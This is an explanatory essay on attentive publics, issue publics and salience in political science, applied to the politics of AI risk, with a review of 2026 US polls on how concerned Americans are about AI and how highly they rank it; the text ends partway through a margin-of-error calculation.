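# Attentive publics and the politics of low-salience AI risks

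## What attentive publics, issue publics and salience are

Political scientists use the terms attentive public, issue public and salience to describe how unevenly citizens divide their attention among political questions. Most adults follow a few fields and leave the rest to others, and those who follow farm policy seldom follow the courts. The terms grew out of early Cold War debates about how much ordinary Americans could influence foreign policy, and scholars have since used them in research on science, finance and immigration.

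The same question now arises with AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) covers a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet when Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentions technology. From January to July 2026, Gallup (2026) recorded 1% for "advancement of computers/technology" in April and less than half a percent in each of the other months, and its later readings were about 1%. AI policymakers therefore face a public that worries about the technology but ranks other problems well above it.

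### Layers of the public

In *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950), the American political scientist Gabriel Almond divided the public into layers. The widest is the mass public, which includes all adults, most of whom follow few political issues closely. Within it is the attentive public, a minority with the interest and information to follow foreign policy, who form the audience for arguments among officials and opinion leaders. Almond thought everyone else was indifferent to foreign questions except in a crisis. *The "Mood Theory"* (1970), an article in the *American Political Science Review*, tests this claim against survey evidence, and scholars who studied the question during and after the Vietnam War came to see opinion on foreign affairs as much steadier than Almond had. His division of the public into layers remained in use after this dispute.

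Dividing the public into layers by attention does not require a low view of citizens. Jon Miller (2016), in *Civic Scientific Literacy in the United States in 2016*, attributes the layers to issue specialisation. A large society has more policy questions than any one person can follow, so people choose among them. A farmer who knows the crop insurance rules in detail belongs to the attentive public for agriculture but quite possibly not to the one for foreign policy.

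Miller, a social scientist who has surveyed American attitudes to science since 1979, developed a way to measure the size of Almond's attentive public. The US National Science Foundation used the method in its surveys, and Science & Engineering Indicators' *Science and Technology* (2002) gives the criteria. People belong to the attentive public for an issue if they are very interested in it, feel very well informed about it, and regularly read the news, which in 2001 meant a daily newspaper, a news magazine or a magazine on the subject. People who are very interested but do not feel very well informed make up the "interested public", and everyone else belongs to the "residual public".

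The second test deliberately measures whether people feel well informed, because those who believe they understand an issue are more willing to write to a legislator about it, whether or not they are right. It is also harder to pass than the first. In 2016 Miller found that 52% of American adults were very interested in science and technology, 19% felt well informed, and 17% qualified as attentive. Nearly everyone who felt informed was also interested, but two-thirds of those who were interested did not qualify because they did not feel informed.

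Estimates of the size of this group vary. Miller (1983), in *Scientific Literacy*, reported that about 20% of American adults followed scientific matters regularly, based on surveys from 1979 and 1981. Science & Engineering Indicators gives 14% for 1997, 10% for 2001 and 17% for 2016. These figures should be compared with caution. The 2016 definition uses only the first two tests and treats news-reading as typical of attentive people, not as a requirement, so it may include more people. The 2001 survey had a response rate of 39% and overrepresented highly educated people, who are more likely to be attentive. The attentive share rises from 3% among people without a high school diploma to 23% among those with graduate or professional degrees, so the true share in 2001 may have been below 10%. For a field as broad as science and technology, a fair estimate is between a tenth and a fifth of adults.

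A tenth of American adults was still some 20 million people in 2001. NASW (2002), from the National Association of Science Writers, told members that when they thought they were addressing the general public, they were probably reaching the science-attentive. Miller similarly claims that when a dispute over science policy opens up, the attentive public is the one that decision-makers see and hear. Miller's surveys of citizens cannot test this claim, since they contain no evidence about decision-makers. Miller did find the attentive more favourable to organised science than the population at large, so if the claim is true, an official who listened only to them would have heard a friendlier public than the real one.

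Philip Converse, another political scientist, looked for people with strong views rather than people with good information. His essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) draws on interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

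Converse then asked what kind of population gives such answers. One question, on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people never changed their views and everybody else answered at random. As a rough calculation, if a share *p* of people hold fixed views and the others toss a coin, the proportion who land on the same side twice is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, which equals 13/20 when *p* = 0.3. On this model, seven people in ten had no real opinion on the typical question, although all of them might have given the interviewer one. The other questions fitted the model less well, and Converse thought a few people had sincerely changed their minds on those issues.

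Converse called this hard core an issue public: the people who care strongly about one particular issue and may vote, donate or campaign on it. He sketched eight issue publics, the smallest with less than 20% of the electorate and none with a clear majority. They overlapped somewhat more than chance would predict, but they did not nest inside one another, so someone could care about race policy and be indifferent to foreign aid, or the reverse. Christopher Achen and other critics later blamed much of the instability in people's answers on vague survey questions, which would make the real cores larger than Converse's. Converse had already reported a finding that partly answers this criticism. Among people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, answers to the standard question on it were nearly as stable as party loyalty.

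In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, John Zaller (2012) concludes that his influential 1992 book neglected these narrow, mostly separate groups. The book explained how people pick up positions from party leaders, but by 2012 there was good evidence that people give positions picked up this way little weight when they vote. An issue public, by contrast, is a group whose members' opinions do affect what they do.

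Attentive publics and issue publics are different, though they can share members. Someone may read about nuclear fusion for thirty years and never base a vote on it, while a parent who wants phones out of classrooms may vote on that issue alone and read no other news about technology.

The last of the older ideas is latent opinion, which surveys miss. V. O. Key, a political scientist at Harvard, described it in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) as views that are inactive now but that politicians expect an event or a campaign could arouse. Zaller's example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no commitment that deep, but Kennedy acted as though voters had it, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right. Nobody can check a latent opinion that is never aroused, so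 a politician's guess about it is sometimes the best evidence available.

### Opinion, concern and salience

Salience is how important an issue is to people relative to other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. For example, a nurse in Ohio might tell a pollster that she favours a law requiring companies to test powerful AI models for safety, which is her opinion. She might also say, when asked, that AI worries her, which is concern. But if she then names health-care costs as the country's main problem, and in November votes for the candidate with the better plan for those costs even though he opposes the AI law, the salience of AI is low for her. She is part of the majority for AI regulation in the polls and has helped to elect an opponent of it, yet her answers and her vote are consistent.

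Salience can change votes even when opinions stay the same. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) cites research on immigration showing that the rise in far-right voting follows the growing salience of the issue more closely than any change in voters' views. Opponents of immigration also tend to care about it more than supporters do. An issue public therefore need not be representative of the population, and the side with fewer people may have more who act on the issue.

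Researchers usually measure salience with the most important problem question, an open survey question that asks people to name the country's main problem. This measure has two limits that matter for AI. First, people name very few problems. In July 2026 Gallup's percentages added up to 133%, or about one and a third answers per person, so an issue that millions of people would rank third could be missing from the results. Second, the question is about the country. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist at Stanford, has long distinguished how important an issue is to a person from how important that person thinks it is to the nation. A pensioner may call a distant war the nation's gravest problem without worrying about it, and a laid-off illustrator may think about AI every day but still tell Gallup that the main problem is poor leadership.

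According to research by Krosnick and co-authors that Culpepper and colleagues review, personal importance changes slowly because it rests on how people see themselves and where they stand in society. Judgments of national importance shift more easily, and many studies find that they respond to news coverage, politicians' cues and events. Culpepper and colleagues expect that bad news about a company can raise personal importance too, so the point is disputed. People belong to an issue public when the issue is personally important to them, which Gallup's 1% does not measure. The issue public for AI could therefore be several times larger than 1% of adults.

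Salience sometimes jumps after a focusing event, a sudden, striking event such as an accident or scandal that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, whose definition most political scientists have followed, limits the term to disasters that hurt a particular place or community and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Culpepper and colleagues find this too strict, since it would exclude the 2008 financial crisis, which Goldman Sachs saw coming before the public did. Their wider definition suits AI better, because a developer may know of a failure in its own system long before anyone outside does. A focusing event creates an opening for new policy, but it still takes a policy entrepreneur, someone who has a policy ready and works to get it adopted when an opening appears.

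Quiet politics is policymaking on low-salience issues, where organised interests with expertise have the advantage. Parties and voters have more influence in noisy politics, which is policymaking on high-salience issues.

Responsiveness and congruence both describe how well policy tracks opinion, and people often confuse them. Policy is responsive when proposals with more public support are more likely to be adopted, and congruent when it matches what the majority wants. Suppose legislatures adopt 10% of the proposals that half the public supports and 30% of the proposals that four-fifths support. Policy is then responsive but not very congruent, because 70% of the proposals that four-fifths support still fail.

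### Which AI issues carry risk, and for whom

"AI risk" covers at least five issues. Loss of control is the danger that AI systems will act in ways their makers and users cannot correct or stop. Misuse is the use of AI to cause harm, for instance through cyberattacks, fraud or making weapons. The jobs issue is about lost work and lower pay. Children's safety concerns harm to minors from chatbots and AI-made images. Data centres, which house the computers, raise local questions about electricity bills, water, noise and land.

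Each issue can have its own public. Science & Engineering Indicators reports that in 2001, 31% of Americans were attentive to local schools, 14% to new medical discoveries and 10% to environmental pollution. The groups also differed in make-up, with women more interested than men in schools and medicine and less interested in new inventions and technologies. If AI follows the same pattern, children's safety will draw in many people who would never read an article about loss of control. Direct harm can also create new attention. The same volume cites the film *Erin Brockovich*, whose heroine has no scientific training and teaches herself the science behind a lawsuit. Residents who learn that a data centre is coming to the edge of town are in a similar position, and they may have no view on whether AI could escape human control.

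Survey questions about "AI" combine these publics. One respondent may be thinking of deepfakes and another of the power bill, and both go into the same percentage. The open question can instead miss concern about AI, because a worker who blames AI for a lost job may answer "jobs", which would not count towards technology.

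## Theories of who decides when most people are not paying attention

Governments write most rules while most voters are not paying attention. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about who decides then. Some think organised companies do, while others think politicians hold back because voters might start paying attention before the next election. They also disagree about whether companies lose once the public notices, which matters for AI because it worries many people but affects few votes.

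### The crowd around the fight

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider used the example of a street fight that draws a crowd to argue that every conflict has a few people at its centre and an audience around them, and that the audience usually decides the result. The audience is much larger than either side and seldom splits evenly when it joins in, so a forecast based on the strength of the original fighters is likely to be wrong. He wrote that "the most important strategy of politics is concerned with the scope of conflict" (quoted in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book).

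The losing side in a dispute therefore has a reason to bring in the audience, and the winning side has a reason to keep it out. A school board can keep a dispute small by meeting in private and announcing only its decisions. A campaigner can enlarge it by taking it to a higher level of government. If a dispute moves from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million, its possible audience grows 3,500 times. Politicians can also change the subject, since a party that is losing on one question may win on another that divides voters differently. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* treats this competition for space on a crowded agenda, the "conflict of conflicts", as the book's main contribution.

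Schattschneider thought the people involved in a small political conflict were unrepresentative of those who would join a larger one. Business dominated the organised groups in Washington, and better-off people were more likely to join associations of any kind. "The heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", he wrote. He looked to competition between political parties to correct this, because parties have to win majorities.

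If he was right, AI safety campaigners who lose in a legislative committee will turn to the press, a ballot measure or a higher level of government. A developer that likes the committee's draft will praise careful technical work and ask for more of it. The theory is easy to confirm afterward, since someone can always say that the winner had more of the public on its side. To test it properly, researchers have to establish which side was losing before the conflict grew.

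### Who pays and who benefits

Schattschneider left open which disputes draw in the wider public. James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, thought this depended largely on who would bear the burdens of a policy and who would gain from it. He sketched the idea in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). According to Contemporary Thinkers' account of the 1980 book, he had sent students into government agencies to test economists' theories of regulation, chiefly "capture" theory, the idea that agencies end up serving the industries they regulate.

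Wilson classified policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or on many, and whether their benefits do. Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives his names for the four combinations, which are listed below with a possible AI policy for each.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest group politics: developers must pay authors for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: developers must test powerful models for safety |
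| **Many pay** | Client politics: a tax break for data centres | Majoritarian politics: free AI courses for all adults, paid for from general taxes |

A company that would save $50 million from a tax break will hire lobbyists to get it, while a taxpayer who would lose two dollars will not write a letter. Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that in client politics, the industry and its regulator try to stay out of sight so that the people who pay do not organise. Interest group politics is more visible because both sides are organised. Each side looks for allies and goes to court, and neither wins permanently.

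Safety testing belongs to entrepreneurial politics. The companies that would pay for it know who they are, while the people who would benefit may never learn that a test prevented anything. Judging by these interests alone, we would expect safety laws always to fail, but in the 1960s Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised manufacturers. Wilson argued that politicians can gain a great deal of publicity, at little risk, by attacking an evil they can link to a named company. They have little reason to compromise, since a softened bill loses its moral appeal, so the resulting law may suit the campaign better than it addresses the problem.

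Wilson also distinguished adopting a new policy from amending an old one. Organised groups can rarely put a new kind of regulation on the agenda by themselves. That usually takes a dramatic event, exceptional leadership, a new political elite or years of ideas spreading through the media. After the law passes, people soon take the government's new power for granted, and the debate shifts to who bears the costs. On this view, a first law on powerful AI models would need a dramatic event or an unusually determined politician, while developers and specialists would have more say over later amendments.

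Gustavsson found a gap in Wilson's grid when he applied it to Sweden. If parliament considers cutting a marginal tax rate from 65% to 60%, even the lower rate takes from a few and gives to many compared with having no income tax. But the politicians involved see the cut as a gift to a few at everyone else's expense, because they compare it with the present rate. A bill to relax an AI testing rule raises the same difficulty, since it favours developers compared with current law but burdens them compared with no law. The grid therefore gives a clear prediction only when the analyst knows which comparison the participants are making.

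### Legislators who guess how voters will react

Voters can also influence a law without taking part in the fight over it. V. O. Key, who introduced the idea of latent opinion, defined public opinion as "those opinions held by private persons which governments find it prudent to heed". Andrew Hacker, who quotes the definition in his 1962 review of *Public Opinion and American Democracy*, thought it exemplary for a study of opinion and policy. The definition also covers latent opinion, since a prudent politician will heed that too. Zaller adds that the positions party leaders pass on to their supporters already reflect the leaders' guesses about what the public is likely to want.

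R. Douglas Arnold turned this guess into a procedure in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). Wikisum's *Arnold*, from the same collection of student notes, lists the steps. A member of Congress works out which groups might care about a bill, including those not following it, and estimates which way each would lean and how strongly. For people without a view, the member also estimates the chance that they will form one before the election. The member then weights the groups by size and gives extra weight to loyal supporters. Arnold's attentive publics are narrower than Almond's because they include only people who already have a preference about the particular bill.

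People are more likely to form a view when a policy's effects are large, come soon and fall on their neighbours, and when someone such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader complains about them in public. It also matters whether voters can trace the harm to a legislator's vote, which political scientists call traceability. Leaders who need to pass an unpopular measure often make votes harder to trace by hiding the measure in a large bill. On these criteria, a chatbot that harms a child in the district should frighten a legislator more than a gradual transfer of decisions from officials to AI systems, because the harm has a date and a place and the child's parents can complain publicly.

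In a hypothetical district of 300,000 voters, 70% support a new AI rule and 30% oppose it. Suppose 0.5% of the 210,000 supporters and 3% of the 90,000 opponents care enough to switch their vote over the rule. A legislator who backs it gains 1,050 votes and loses 2,700, a net loss of 1,650, even though most of the district wants the rule. To break even, the legislator would need about 1.3% of supporters to care that much.

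Now suppose that a serious AI accident before the election would raise the share of supporters who switch from 0.5% to 10%, or 21,000 people, while the opponents stay as they are. If *p* is the chance of such an accident, backing the rule pays when

(1 − *p*) × 1,050 + *p* × 21,000 > 2,700.

This holds when *p* is greater than 1,650/19,950, or about 8%. A legislator who thinks the chance of an accident is 2% will oppose the rule, and one who thinks it is 20% will support it, even if they represent identical districts and read the same polls. Companies and campaigners who want to influence legislators therefore have good reason to argue about how likely accidents are.

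The result depends heavily on traceability, because anticipation protects inattentive voters only when a legislator can still lose support over an old vote. If only half of the aroused supporters would find out how their representative had voted, the gain after an accident falls to 10,500 votes and the required chance rises to about 17%. If the legislator can oppose the rule now, change sides the day after the accident and receive the same credit, they have no electoral reason to support it early.

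Recent evidence gives this theory mixed support. Two survey experiments in *The Effect of Policy Traceability on Legislative Incentives* (Mildenberger and Sahn, 2025) found that political elites took traceability into account but prospective voters were indifferent to it. Politicians may be guarding against blame that voters would not assign, although a survey cannot reproduce the anger that follows a real disaster. Other evidence suggests that legislators make few such calculations. Matsusaka (2025) found that their own ideology explained most roll-call votes, with no reliable link to competitive elections or media attention.

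### Quiet politics

Legislators vote on a rule only after other people have drafted it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied that earlier stage by comparing the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The four countries ended up with very different rules, but in each the managers of large firms got the version they preferred, often against strong political opposition. Culpepper (2010) concludes in the book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

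The book, as quoted in the review essay *Quiet politics*, attributes these victories to managers' strong capacity to lobby and to the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise. Campaign donations are not the main cause. Officials need to know what a takeover rule would do to companies, and managers can tell them. Few voters want to read about the subject, so few journalists learn enough to question what managers say.

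Managers also sit on the committees that write the first draft of the rules. In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee had to produce a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange, but not from the unions. It made forty recommendations, which Dutch companies largely ignored. Finance scholars treat the committee as a classic failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers who dominated it kept what they most wanted, their defences against hostile takeovers.

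This advantage weakens when a scandal makes a technical subject interesting. After the energy company Enron collapsed, politicians and reporters had reason to pursue accounting firms' conflicts of interest, and the accountants lost control of the rules. While AI stays at the bottom of voters' priorities, we should expect AI companies to hold a large share of the seats on bodies that set testing standards, and the standards to resemble what those companies already do. Researchers can check this by comparing the companies' early proposals with the final text.

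Quiet politics can also favour groups other than business. In Denmark, Christian Lyhne Ibsen and co-authors found that the strongest trade unions used the same private channels as employers, and Culpepper (2021) accepts the point in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*. Safety researchers whom legislators trust might also win without public attention. A theory of expert power would explain such a victory better than a theory of business power.

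### Does noise weaken business?

The main objection to Culpepper's theory is that it uses salience to explain how much power business has, but companies, parties and campaigners all work to raise or lower salience. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, argue that salience is therefore socially constructed, not inherent in a policy area. In a British poll in March 2014, only 13% of adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later Britain held a referendum on leaving the European Union, and the subject went on to dominate its politics. If powerful companies can keep a subject obscure, its low salience may be an effect of their power as well as a cause.

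Companies can also win in public. German banks campaigned loudly against stricter European capital requirements, which set how much of their own money banks must hold against losses. They persuaded other firms and unions that the rules would cut off credit to small businesses, and the European Union loosened them. Swiss companies defeated a popular proposal for an inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country. The same methods sometimes failed. In 2013, 67.9% of Swiss voters approved an initiative against excessive executive pay that business had opposed. British companies warned that leaving the European Union would damage the economy, but opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear".

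Morgan and Ibsen trace much of this difference to how united business was in each country. Large Swiss firms shared an interest in international expansion and could credibly threaten to invest elsewhere. British business was divided. The manufacturers JCB and Dyson looked to markets outside Europe, some hedge funds wanted to escape European regulation, and other firms kept quiet for fear of offending customers.

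Populism can even distract the public from private deals. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government campaigned on nationalism and immigration while continuing to negotiate privately with the foreign carmakers on which the economy depended. A country could similarly argue furiously in public about AI and children while its officials privately settled the terms for new data centres.

Culpepper concedes much of this. He agrees that private deals survive under populist governments, which are no more averse to them than other governments are. He thinks populism instead threatens the respect for expertise and elites that allowed business to take questions out of public debate. He also accepts that salience is often constructed, but replies that voters in most places care about immigration, trade, executive pay and income taxes. Attention to these subjects rises and falls, but no lobby can make voters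 lose interest in them permanently.

He adds that public attention restrains business only when people receive roughly the same news, a condition the original theory took for granted. If supporters of different parties hear about different events, a scandal may never reach enough voters at once to alarm a government. He also notes that individual firms, above all the technology giants, now matter more than business associations, which allows governments to play firms off against one another. British ministers gained this leverage over large banks after the financial crisis, when each bank began to worry more about its own structure than about the interests the banks shared.

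The reply saves the theory for subjects whose salience is fairly steady, but it gives no way to classify a new one. AI could be like income tax, which affects nearly everyone, or like takeover law. Researchers would also need to measure how united the companies are. If developers who publish their models and developers who sell access to them want different rules, rising salience should hurt them more than it hurt the Swiss exporters.

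### Openings, cycles and bursts

None of these theories explains much about when attention arrives or how long it lasts. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the usual starting point for that question. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in an introduction to research on the framework, describe three separate streams. People argue about problems in the problem stream, specialists work on policies in the policy stream, and the politics stream consists of elections and changes in the public mood. A proposal has its best chance during a short "policy window", when someone can join all three.

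A policy window can open after a focusing event or after something as small as the appointment of a new judge, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention often moves to another subject before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and most windows close unused. An AI accident would then favour the policy entrepreneur who had already drafted a bill, even one written for a different danger. For example, a cyberattack might lead to the passage of a licensing law that its sponsors had drafted to address loss of control.

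In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem fades for predictable reasons. He divided the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. In the first, a bad situation exists but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic event shocks the public, which believes that a quick solution is possible. In the third, people learn what the solution would cost and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, they become discouraged, threatened or bored, and lose interest. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government created at the peak usually survive. For example, the US Office of Economic Opportunity, set up during the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, was still operating after poverty had dropped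 out of the headlines.

Downs did not expect every problem to follow this course. Those that do usually harm a minority, often less than 15% of the population, through arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they do not stay exciting. Some AI risks fit this description better than others. Job losses in a few occupations fit well, since many other people gain from cheaper services, but loss of control does not, because it would threaten everyone and has not yet produced a steady group of victims. AI may also hold people's interest longer than smog did if it keeps producing surprises.

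Downs based his issue-attention cycle on his own impression of the environmental issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea more widely by counting organisational changes in the US federal government. These changes came in cycles whose timing varied by policy area, and they peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. This supports the claim that institutions created during periods of high attention remain after it fades. It does not show that those institutions solved the problem, or that public concern caused their creation.

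The American political scientists Baumgartner and Jones put more weight on what happens between peaks of public attention. In their 1993 model, a small group of officials, companies and specialists can control a subject for decades while everyone else accepts a favourable picture of it, and policy changes little from year to year. When critics change that picture and find a court, committee or level of government that will listen, new participants arrive and attract others. The old arrangement can then collapse within a few years, as it did for nuclear power in the United States. Baumgartner, Jones and their collaborators later tracked attention to policy over periods of about fifty years and found both long stability and sudden change.

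Under this model, a short study of AI policy could easily mislead, because several years of industry success would look the same whether they were a stable arrangement or the last stretch before a burst of policy change. The model does not predict when a burst will come, so it is hard to refute within any one period. It does imply that policy will not move smoothly as public support grows, which conflicts with the view that legislators continually adjust to what voters might want.

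### Where the predictions conflict

| Question about AI policy | One prediction | A rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What happens while salience stays low? | Legislators protect inattentive voters if an accident seems likely and votes are traceable (anticipation) | Companies shape the rules through expertise and committee seats (quiet politics) |
| Who makes the issue public? | The side that is losing in private (scope of conflict) | An outside event, whichever side is losing (policy windows) |
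| What happens to companies when salience rises? | They lose influence (quiet politics) | They can still win if they are united and can threaten to leave (the 2021 critics) |
| What passes after an accident? | A bill that someone had already drafted (policy windows) | A bill shaped by the campaign against a named company (entrepreneurial politics) |
| What remains when attention fades? | New agencies that keep working (issue-attention cycle) | Rules that companies gradually win back in amendments (quiet politics) |
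| How does policy change over a decade? | Step by step, as the electoral risk of inaction grows (anticipation) | Hardly at all, then very quickly (stability and bursts) |

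## What surveys show about concern over AI and its priority for voters

Legislators have reason to fear voters over AI only if enough voters would act on their views about it. American pollsters tried to measure this many times around the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In polls taken within a few weeks of each other, the share of people to whom AI mattered ranged from 1% to more than a third, mostly because the questions differed.

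### Concern about AI

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, a quarter about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

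Quinnipiac University's polling that month found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and large majorities in favor of AI safeguards. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 91% of 1,202 adults thought AI guardrails were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The polling firm YouGov asked how serious the risks were, and its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious.

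People can agree with most of these questions without giving anything up. AP-NORC's respondents could give high priority to human control, workers' jobs and technological innovation all at once, so their answers do not show which they would sacrifice. Quinnipiac's question did include a trade-off, since it paired safety standards with slower development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and for them a slower pace is a benefit. The 86% figure would be more informative if the question had mentioned a drawback that people dislike, such as higher taxes.

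Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. In AP-NORC's polling, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap on YouGov's question was 24 points. Some of this difference may have little to do with AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup polling in which Democrats, whose party was out of power, rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. AP-NORC found similar shares of both parties in favour of keeping AI under human control.

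Voters who worry about AI have no obvious party to support. In July, the Pew Research Center asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with in twelve policy areas. On AI, 23% agreed with the Republicans, 22% with the Democrats and 51% with neither (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). The next-highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 39% trusted neither. AI could therefore matter to many people and still have little effect on elections.

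### Priority for voters

Gallup asks an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" This is a much harder test than any of these, because respondents have to weigh each worry against all the others. In September 2026, 30% of adults named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. The category that would include AI, "advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in August and September, up from less than half a percent in May, June and July. That category also covers other technology, so the share for AI alone may be smaller still.

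Pew's July survey also asked registered voters, in an open question, to name the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress in their district to talk about. Economic subjects came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform with 9% and immigration with 7%. Fewer than 4% named AI, which put it below the threshold for inclusion in the published results.

After the election Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters what had driven their choice. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. The poll therefore shows both high concern about AI and low salience.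 This evidence is thin because Buchanan gave the figure aloud, Mills reports neither the sample size nor the exact wording, and people often misjudge why they voted as they did. Still, the result agrees with Gallup's, even though Gallup asked a different question.

Other polls from the same weeks put AI far higher. AP-NORC interviewed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, and 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, EconoTimes reports, well below the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). Peoples and Sanders (2026), in *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*, note that immigration and crime were also lower priorities than the economy in this poll. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote.

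Lange (2026), in *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*, reports that 42% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll on the eve of the election called limiting the construction of data centres very important or the most important issue. When the poll asked the same voters for the top issue in deciding how to vote, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, so at most 13% could have chosen data centres.

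### Why the question changes the answer

| Poll (2026) | What respondents did | Result for AI or data centres | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the country's main problem in their own words | 1% | Gallup |
| Pew, July | Named one issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4% | Daniller and colleagues |
| Cygnal, November | Chose what had driven their vote | 1% | Mills |
| AP-NORC, October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
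| Gallup, October | Rated how important data-centre construction was to their vote | 30% "extremely important" | EconoTimes |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October–November | Rated the importance of limiting data centres | 42% "very important" or "most important" | Lange |

The first three polls in the table limited how many issues people could choose, while the last three let them rate as many issues highly as they liked.

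The nurse in Ohio who favours testing AI models but votes on health-care costs might rank AI fifth, behind health care, prices, the Iran war and immigration. If Gallup calls, she names health-care costs, not AI. If a pollster asks for her top three issues, a mild form of forced ranking, she still leaves out AI. If the pollster then asks her to rate each issue separately, she may well call all five very important. If everyone in the country answered as she does, AI would score 0% on the first two questions and 100% on the third.

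Polls that ask people to rate each issue let them call many issues important. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures for the economy, the cost of living, health care, Iran and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent put more than three of these five subjects among the most important. The 35% for AI means little on its own, but it can be compared with the 85% for the economy because the same people rated both in the same way. Pew's October ratings gave a similar figure for the economy, which 84% of registered voters called very important to their vote. In Gallup's open question in September, all economic problems together drew only 31%.

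When respondents choose from a closed list, the list may remind them of issues they would not otherwise have thought of. This makes Cygnal's 1% more striking than Gallup's, since AI was on Cygnal's list and still few voters chose it. A list can also leave an issue out. The February 2026 poll behind Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most in November: the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes or climate change. Voters whose main worry was AI had no matching answer, so the poll could not have detected a rise in its salience.

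The best survey question to use depends on what one wants to predict. Choosing between two candidates for Congress resembles answering a forced-choice question, because a voter has one vote and must weigh every issue at once. The 1% figures are therefore the better guide to congressional elections, and they imply that AI decided very few votes in 2026. In a referendum on a single AI law, voters would not have to weigh AI against prices, so broad concern could decide the result. Ratings would probably predict turnout and interest better in that case, and polls on the law itself would predict which side won.

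None of these questions measures how important AI is to the respondent personally, which is what defines an issue public. AP-NORC's question comes closest because it is about the respondent's own vote, but it almost certainly overstates the size of the group, since many of the 35% would also have listed three or four other issues and voted on those. Gallup's open question understates it because it is about the country. Surveys from 2026 therefore place the American issue public for AI between about 1% and about a third of adults. Pollsters could narrow that range by asking whether AI would lead people to vote against a candidate they otherwise liked, and whether they had given money or written to a legislator about AI.

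### Ten people in a thousand

Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July 2026, and after weighting to match the population, about three were in the technology category. Gallup prints an asterisk in place of any share below half a percent, so going from five respondents to six would change the published figure from an asterisk to 1%. The apparent rise between July and August may therefore reflect a handful of respondents.

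Now suppose that the share of Americans who would name AI really doubled, from 1% to 2%, between two monthly polls. Gallup's margin of error is 4 percentage points, which is what a simple random sample of 600 would have. (Weighting makes 1,200 interviews less informative than they look.) The margin of error for the difference between two such polls is

1.96 × √[(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 600],

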